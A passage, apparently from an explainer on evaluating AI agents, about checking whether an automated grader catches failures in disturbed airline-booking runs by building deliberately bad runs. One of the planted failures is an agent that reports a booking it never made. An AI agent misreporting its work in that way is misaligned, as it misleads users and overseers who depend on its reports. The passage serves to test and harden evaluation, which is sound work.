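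These figures don't show whether a disturbance changes the error rate. To find out, a tester could have people review 100 random runs from each condition, which would take about 36 hours. In the example with hidden losses, the tester would expect about ten bad runs and probably no false passes in the clean sample, and about 20 bad runs and four false passes in the disturbed one. Those counts are too small to show that the rate has changed.

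It is easier to build the bad runs on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues did, and to model them on failures the disturbance is likely to cause. For the airline, these could include a run that stops after a tool fault, one that changes the flight but forgets the bag, and one that reports a booking it never made. The checker should mark all three as failures before anyone relies on its scores.
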